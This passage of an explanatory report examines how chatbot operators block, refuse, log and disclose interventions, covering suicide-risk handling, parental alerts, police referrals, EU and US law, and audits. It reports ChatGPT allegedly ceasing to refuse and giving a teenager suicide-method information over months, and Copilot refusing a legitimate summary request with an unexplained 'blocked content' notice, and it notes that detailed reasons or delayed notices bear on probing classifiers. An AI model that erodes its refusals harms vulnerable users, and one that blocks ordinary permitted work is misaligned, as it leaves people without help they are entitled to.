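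That demand conflicts with what many of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted, since they felt abandoned when a chatbot withdrew. But a model can refuse to discuss methods without ending the conversation, and the most serious allegation against ChatGPT is that it gave Adam information about them. Ending the chat makes more sense if the operator can't rely on the model to keep refusing over months, and Adam's parents say ChatGPT failed to do so.

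The courts have not yet settled these questions. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families pursuing their cases in San Francisco. By December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### OpenAI's plan to end some chats

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end chats in which the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, the company may temporarily pause the user's account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The plan covers violence against other people, so it does not give the Raine family what they asked for.

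Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs. Some people are horrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, and they may describe these thoughts again and again for reassurance. A classifier could label this as fixation. If ChatGPT closed the chat, that would seem to confirm that they were dangerous.

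OpenAI says teenagers will still be able to use ChatGPT to seek support, calm a conflict or reach a trusted adult. It is working on a way to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account over repeated discussion of violence. Since July it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. In those cases the parent would learn of a problem even though the conversation was over.

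### Tests of parental alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in what the company calls limited high-risk situations. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders as part of a new mode, ChatGPT for Teens.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the American non-profit Common Sense Media in October, tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Parents were alerted only when an account already had weeks of sensitive conversations. There were two alerts overall, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450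 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

Many of the 450 prompts may not have met OpenAI's threshold, which could partly explain why there were only two alerts. The results from the new accounts are harder to explain. The Institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Such a rule would reduce false alarms from song lyrics, dark jokes and homework on *Romeo and Juliet*. But it would also miss a teenager who has just found the courage to tell someone, and parents who received no alert might wrongly assume their child was fine.

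After the launch, ChatGPT's visible replies also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Institute thought were warranted. However, The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm in the tests. A system can therefore enforce its rules well but respond poorly to distress, and an operator that measured only forbidden answers would not notice the problem.

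The Institute is partly funded by AI companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Its testers were also adults imitating teenagers, and OpenAI's systems may have detected this.

### Human reviewers and the police

OpenAI is more willing to involve outsiders when the danger is to someone other than the user. Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that a small team of trained staff reviews a conversation if OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and that the user need not have named the target, means and time.

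The company took a different position on self-harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes its statement that it was not referring such cases to the police, "to respect people’s privacy". This also makes practical sense, because the woman who feared calling 988 would presumably tell a chatbot much less if it might send officers to her home.

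OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, roughly one for every five million weekly users. It gives no breakdown, and nobody outside the company can tell how many were justified. Many users were angry to learn that the company reported conversations at all, while others think it reports too few. AI Law Wiki (2026) says that OpenAI employees raised alarms internally about violent plans that the company had not passed on to the police, and that after a tragedy in Canada, OpenAI promised the Canadian government it would strengthen its referral process.

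Alerts always reduce privacy, because someone has to read the conversation or at least learn what it was about. Parents may be the right people to tell, but they may also be the reason the teenager is in distress. There would be many false alarms, because serious crises are rare. A parent who receives several mistaken alerts may ignore the next one, and a teenager whose joke alarmed a parent may stop using the chatbot for anything personal.

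Even a justified alert can stop someone from confiding further. A psychologist in Tang and colleagues' study described clients who felt betrayed after she reported a risk of suicide, and who then refused to tell her anything more. She could often rebuild their trust over time, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

The operator can avoid some of these problems by letting the user decide whom to tell. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that in 2025 OpenAI was exploring one-click messages or calls to friends, family or emergency services, with suggested wording for starting the conversation. This would do nothing for someone who didn't want help, but it would suit people like the student, who are exhausted and may not know how to begin.

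### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots (systems that can meet a person's social needs) to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express them to a crisis service. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

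The law makes it very hard to defend showing the user no response to these messages. An operator could still delete a message about suicide before it reached the model, but it would have to show the user a referral, which would reveal that the system had reacted to something.

However, the law requires little beyond the referral. An operator could comply by showing a fixed notice and a phone number, the sort of response that Tang and colleagues' participants found dismissive. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules will encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court. The annual count would also record only how often a chatbot recommended help, not whether anyone received it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT recommended help to Adam Raine more than 100 times.

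The student's message might not trigger the law. "I can't cope" is a sign of distress but does not mention suicide or self-harm, so the operator would have to decide for itself how to respond.

### Answering the disclosure and withholding the rest

An operator can refuse the dangerous part of a request and still respond to the distress of the person who made it. This applies the partial answers that OpenAI trains its models to give. In the student's case, the model might write, "I won't write a fake note, but weeks without sleep sounds awful. Are you safe at the moment? If you are, I can help you tell your teacher what's been going on." The student then knows that the chatbot won't write the note and that it has read the rest of the message.

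The same approach can work when the request and the disclosure are in the same sentence. If someone asks about ways to end their life, the model can decline to discuss methods and ask directly whether they are in danger now. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, because making even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. Another said clinicians judge urgency by asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means. A model could use such questions to decide how strongly to press for outside help, though Tang and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot can do this reliably.

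When the meaning is unclear, a question is also better than a refusal. The man who was chatting about alcohol suggested that the system could check whether it had understood him. A crime writer and a person in crisis may ask the same thing, and a gentle question is only a small inconvenience to the writer.

This alternative needs both a model that can read the flagged message and a separate check on what the model writes. The check is essential because the model may stop refusing after many turns, as the Raine family alleges ChatGPT did. The alternative also doesn't settle a disagreement among the people Tang and colleagues interviewed. Some wanted the chatbot to keep listening after a refusal, in a mode where it would say less but let them continue writing. Several professionals thought a chatbot should hand over to a human as soon as possible, since it can't observe the person and might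 prevent them from finding better help. The professionals' caution seems right for someone at immediate risk, but it is less convincing for a tired student with an essay due on Friday, who may need a sympathetic reply and some help with an email.

An operator that might alert a parent or a reviewer should say so before anyone confides in the chatbot. Therapists already do this. One of those interviewed tells every patient at the start that she has to act if she believes they may kill themselves. People would probably tell fewer secrets to a chatbot that gave the same warning, but those who did confide in it would know who else might find out.

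## What laws and oversight research say users should be told

Laws often require only one of two disclosures: a general warning that messages may be flagged, or a notice to a user whose own conversation has been flagged. The warning helps people decide whether to use a service, while the notice lets them respond to a particular mistake. An operator that gives the general warning still has to decide after each flag whether to tell the user, just as a therapist who warns new patients that she may have to report a risk of suicide still has to decide whether to tell a patient when she makes a report.

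### Five levels of disclosure

An operator can disclose an intervention at five levels. In the student's case, they might work like this:

1. Published policy: the operator publishes a rule against forged documents and explains that automated checks enforce it.
2. Event notice: the student sees that the system blocked the message at turn three.
3. Reason: the student learns that the request for a fake doctor's note caused the block.
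4. Route of appeal: the student can ask for a review, ideally by a person.
5. Records open to auditors: an outsider can examine how often the classifier blocks messages and how often it is wrong.

An operator could open its records to auditors without notifying users. But users can't appeal an intervention they don't know about, and an appeal is mostly guesswork if the operator gives no reason. An audit would come too late to help the student before Friday, but it could reveal faults that no single user can see, such as a classifier that blocks one dialect more often than another.

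| Intervention | Policy | Event notice | Reason | Appeal | Records open to auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion under an unpublished rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fable 5's original hidden limits, disclosed only in the system card | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025 | In part | Only if the user asked | No | No | No |
| A flat "I can't help with that" | Usually | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
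| Fable 5's visible fallback | Yes | Yes | A broad category, for developers | A form or feedback button | No |
| Removal of a post from a very large social media platform in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column includes only access that a law or a published commitment guarantees. The bottom row shows what EU law requires, but platforms don't always comply.

### The Santa Clara Principles and the duty to give reasons

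Most of these demands come from campaigns about social media. In May 2018, a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics created the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that take down posts or suspend accounts. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarises them. Platforms should publish how many posts and accounts they act against, tell everyone what they prohibit, give each affected user the reason, and provide a robust appeals process. The principles are voluntary and cover content that users publish, not questions they ask a chatbot.

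The EU made similar demands binding in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. In the Council of the EU's text, Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A hosting service that restricts something a user provided because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day the restriction begins. In the statement, the service must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, name the law or rule it relied on, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision.

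Article 17 covers reduced visibility as well as deletion. The act's introductory notes list shadow banning as a form of reduced visibility, so an EU forum that used Citadel's problem user bit today would generally have to tell the user.

Article 17 doesn't require a service to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so platforms can still hide spam without telling the spammer. It also doesn't require reasons when the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or when an authority orders the removal. If there is an order, another article requires the service to inform the user of it.

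A statement of reasons can still be too vague to help a user contest a decision. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint by the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, alleges that Facebook users often could not tell why they had lost a post or an account. Users who asked allegedly often got no more detail or waited a long time for a reply, which made the decisions hard to contest. A chatbot notice that cited only "our usage policies" would have the same problem.

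### How far the act reaches into private chats

Private chatbot conversations fit awkwardly into the DSA, because its duties depend on the kind of service.

| Kind of service | Main duties | What this means for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary, such as a service that carries or stores users' information | Explain moderation rules and tools, and report on moderation every year | OpenAI publishes yearly reports that cover ChatGPT |
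| Hosting service | Give a statement of reasons | Arguably covers saved messages, but probably not the model's replies |
| Online platform, which also spreads users' information to the public | Offer a free complaint system and outside dispute settlement | Unlikely to cover a private chat, though a publicly shared one is closer |
| Very large search engine | Assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers data | Applies to ChatGPT's search function from January 2027 |

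One can reasonably argue that OpenAI hosts its users' messages, because ChatGPT saves past chats. If it does, and it deleted turn three from the saved chat for breaking a rule, it would owe the student a statement of reasons. This duty is less clear if the message stays on the screen and the software only leaves it out of the model's context. The student can still see the message, and nobody else ever could, so the operator has not reduced its visibility in any ordinary sense.

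Refusals and weakened answers are even harder to fit into Article 17, because the user's message stays in place and the operator withholds or alters its own model's output. However, the article also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part". That might include OpenAI's practice of sending all of a flagged Codex customer's requests to an older model, since the customer loses part of the service because of what they typed. The case is weaker when only one message goes to a fallback model. The act's wording doesn't settle these questions.

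The duty to run a complaint system is easier to rule out for AI chat systems, because it applies to services that make users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The act excludes email and private messaging for that reason, and a conversation with a model normally has no human reader other than the user.

OpenAI's reports seem to follow a similar reading. For 2024, OpenAI listed moderation measures such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared chats, restricting custom versions of ChatGPT and removing forum posts, but not refusals or blocked prompts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers both the chat interface and search. It states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" but does not specify which ones.

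OpenAI also promises less in its published policy than Article 17 requires. Under *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify you with details and reasons" after it takes enforcement action, but Article 17 makes notice compulsory in the cases it covers. Users can appeal by email.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search for the six months to 30 September.

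The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web to do so, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Most conversations may involve no search, and in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one.

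The designation gives outsiders more access to OpenAI's data but gives users no new right to be notified. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental well-being. A researcher might ask how often ChatGPT's safety router moves distressed users to another model. OpenAI could object that the router belongs to the chat function, so whether the researcher gets the data may depend on how the Commission interprets "related systems".

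### What AI laws require developers to report

Laws written specifically for AI mostly require developers to inform governments, business customers or the general public, and do little for the person whose message a classifier has flagged.

The EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This notice doesn't cover what the system did with their messages. Developers of general-purpose models must also give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, including risk reports to the EU's AI Office.

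The duty to explain a model's limitations is the most relevant to hidden limits. A developer that secretly weakened its model would struggle to describe it accurately to business customers, though a general description might satisfy the duty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish any general restrictions on its use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires a published safety plan and incident reports. Neither law requires operators to notify users whose messages they block. California's SB 243 does require an on-screen crisis referral, but only after a user has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm.

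A developer could probably meet many of the publication duties with a system card like the one for Fable 5, so these laws mostly require only published policies and some reporting to governments.

### An unexplained refusal by Copilot

In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) argues that a refusal is an exercise of power for which someone should be accountable. The paper begins with a request to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content" without explaining who had blocked it or why. It declined again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting the paper, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the texts.

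El Touny classifies the refusal under three headings: a developer's block on a sensitive subject, a rule against dangerous information and a filter for graphic material. An outsider can't tell whether this classification is right, and the cause affects what the user can do next. If a filter had reacted to bloody pictures in the article, El Touny could have pasted in the text alone. If Microsoft had a rule against the subject, El Touny could only have objected to the rule or used another chatbot.

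Copilot gave a fuller reason when El Touny pressed it. But a model may not have information about why a separate filter acted, so its explanation may be a guess. An operator that wants to give users reliable reasons should take them from the filter's records, not from the model. El Touny suggests that a warning about graphic material, an age check or a sentence about the subject's sensitivity would have been better than "blocked content".

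This is one person's experience with one product, so it can't show that Microsoft generally suppresses the subject. El Touny's comparison with historical censorship is also strained, since three rival chatbots answered the same request. But El Touny points out that some people may have access only to Copilot through their country or organisation, and an unexplained block is harder for them to get around.

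### A log that records which model answered

Nobody can investigate a refusal later unless someone has recorded it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes a testing tool called Inspect that records them. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect does this with Claude models that can pass a declined request to another model. Inspect records which model the tester asked for and which one answered, counts the fallbacks in each test run, and marks where in the transcript the second model took over. It also records later turns that go straight to the second model, even though Anthropic's own replies don't mark those turns.

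Without such a log, testers can easily misread their results. If no fallback model is available, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. Testers can instead set Inspect to treat every refusal as an error, so they notice it immediately.

The log is incomplete because, according to UK AISI, Anthropic's interface doesn't report the category of a refusal once a fallback has answered. Testers can therefore see that a classifier acted, but not why. Inspect's cost estimate may also be too low, because Anthropic charges for some categories and not others. Anthropic's guide describes a marker that includes the category, so either the guide or UK AISI's account may be out of date.

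Inspect can record only what the operator reveals. If Anthropic had weakened a Fable 5 answer by altering the prompt on its own servers, Inspect would have logged an ordinary answer from Fable 5. An auditor looking for hidden interventions needs the operator's internal log.

In that log, a useful entry for the student's message might contain the time, the classifier's version and score, the rule and the action that followed. It should also record whether the student saw a notice and which model answered. Leaving out the message itself would protect the student's privacy, but then an auditor couldn't judge whether the flag was a mistake. One solution is to keep the full text for a small random sample of flags and limit who can read it.

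### Error rates, audits and appeals

The DSA requires yearly moderation reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. In its report for 2024, OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in its moderation model over the previous version. The figure comes from an internal test of how well the model catches violations while avoiding false alarms. It doesn't show how often the model is wrong, because a model can improve by 42% and still make many errors.

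An operator could publish an accurate error rate and still make its classifier look much better than it is. In the earlier hypothetical example, the classifier wrongly flags only 0.5% of acceptable messages, but 84% of its flags are wrong. A useful report would give both figures and estimate how many prohibited messages the classifier misses. Separate figures for each subject and language would also help, since the average in the unsigned test of Fable 5's classifiers hid large differences between subjects.

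Outsiders also need a way to check the operator's figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that its hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who drew 10,000 requests at random would expect only three to be affected, too few to measure the rate reliably. With the internal log, the auditor could count every intervention and then review a sample for mistakes. To check that the log is complete, the auditor should also send test messages that ought to trigger the classifier and see whether they appear in it.

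Audits under the DSA already cover large search engines, social media and marketplaces. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) finds that results are steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. Chat classifiers may be even harder to audit, because the evidence is private conversations rather than public posts.

Where the DSA requires a complaint system, qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so a platform can't rely on software alone to decide complaints. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform must reverse a decision that proves unjustified. A review that takes a week will rarely come in time to help a chatbot user with the affected conversation. It is more useful for lifting an account restriction or correcting a classifier that would otherwise repeat the mistake.

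OpenAI already accepts some complaints that could cover automated checks. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* offers a form to British users who think the company has used automated tools to moderate content in a way its terms don't allow.

Operators also have to answer the complaints they receive. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users with an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, with all 20 reports coming from one account, and the group was reporting harmful answers rather than appealing against blocked messages. Still, an auditor has good reason to check how many appeals receive a reply.

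### Reasons to disclose less

A detailed reason can help someone evade a classifier. Article 17 leaves some room for giving less detail, because a statement only has to be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A broad category like those in Anthropic's refusals might be enough.

Disclosure can also expose private information. A log of who triggered a self-harm classifier would be very damaging if it leaked. An event notice might reveal too much to a parent or partner who shares the user's device. If another person reported the message, the notice could expose them, so the DSA allows platforms to name that person only when strictly necessary.

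In other cases, the law may forbid or delay a notice. Many countries prohibit banks from telling customers they have been reported for suspected money laundering, so a bank could break the law if its chatbot disclosed such a report. When an authority orders an online service to remove content or hand over a user's data, the DSA allows national law to delay the notice to the user, particularly during criminal proceedings.

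OpenAI's handling of child sexual abuse material shows why the timing of an explanation matters. If its software flags an uploaded image or video, the company temporarily removes the file while a person checks it. It reports confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for such reports. A detailed explanation during the check might prompt an offender to destroy evidence.

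These cases justify only limited secrecy, because an operator can normally tell someone that it has blocked a message without revealing that it has reported them. The bank's chatbot could also decline to discuss reports whether or not one exists.

A more common problem is that users who see too many notices learn to dismiss them unread. For an agent that reads many web pages, a single line under the answer with a link to the details would be less tiresome than a pop-up for each removal. An operator could reserve more prominent notices for changes to the user's own words.

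### Whether later notices or published totals are enough

A delayed notice suits a police investigation, because the operator can tell the user once secrecy is no longer needed. It is less effective against people who probe a classifier. If every notice arrived a week late, someone who rewords a message after each result would need about twenty weeks for twenty attempts, instead of a few minutes. But they could send a thousand versions at once and read all the results the following week. The delay would also mean that the student learned about the blocked message after the essay was due.

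Published totals protect privacy and avoid clutter, but users can't find their own case in them. For example, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 child-safety reports that the company made from January to June 2026. Totals would also suit filters that remove planted instructions from web pages.

For the user's own messages, an immediate notice with few details meets most of these concerns. The operator can later give a fuller reason to people who appeal or who verify their identity, as security professionals can do to regain access in Codex. When the law forbids even a brief notice, the operator can log the legal ground so that an auditor can later check whether the silence was necessary and ended on time.
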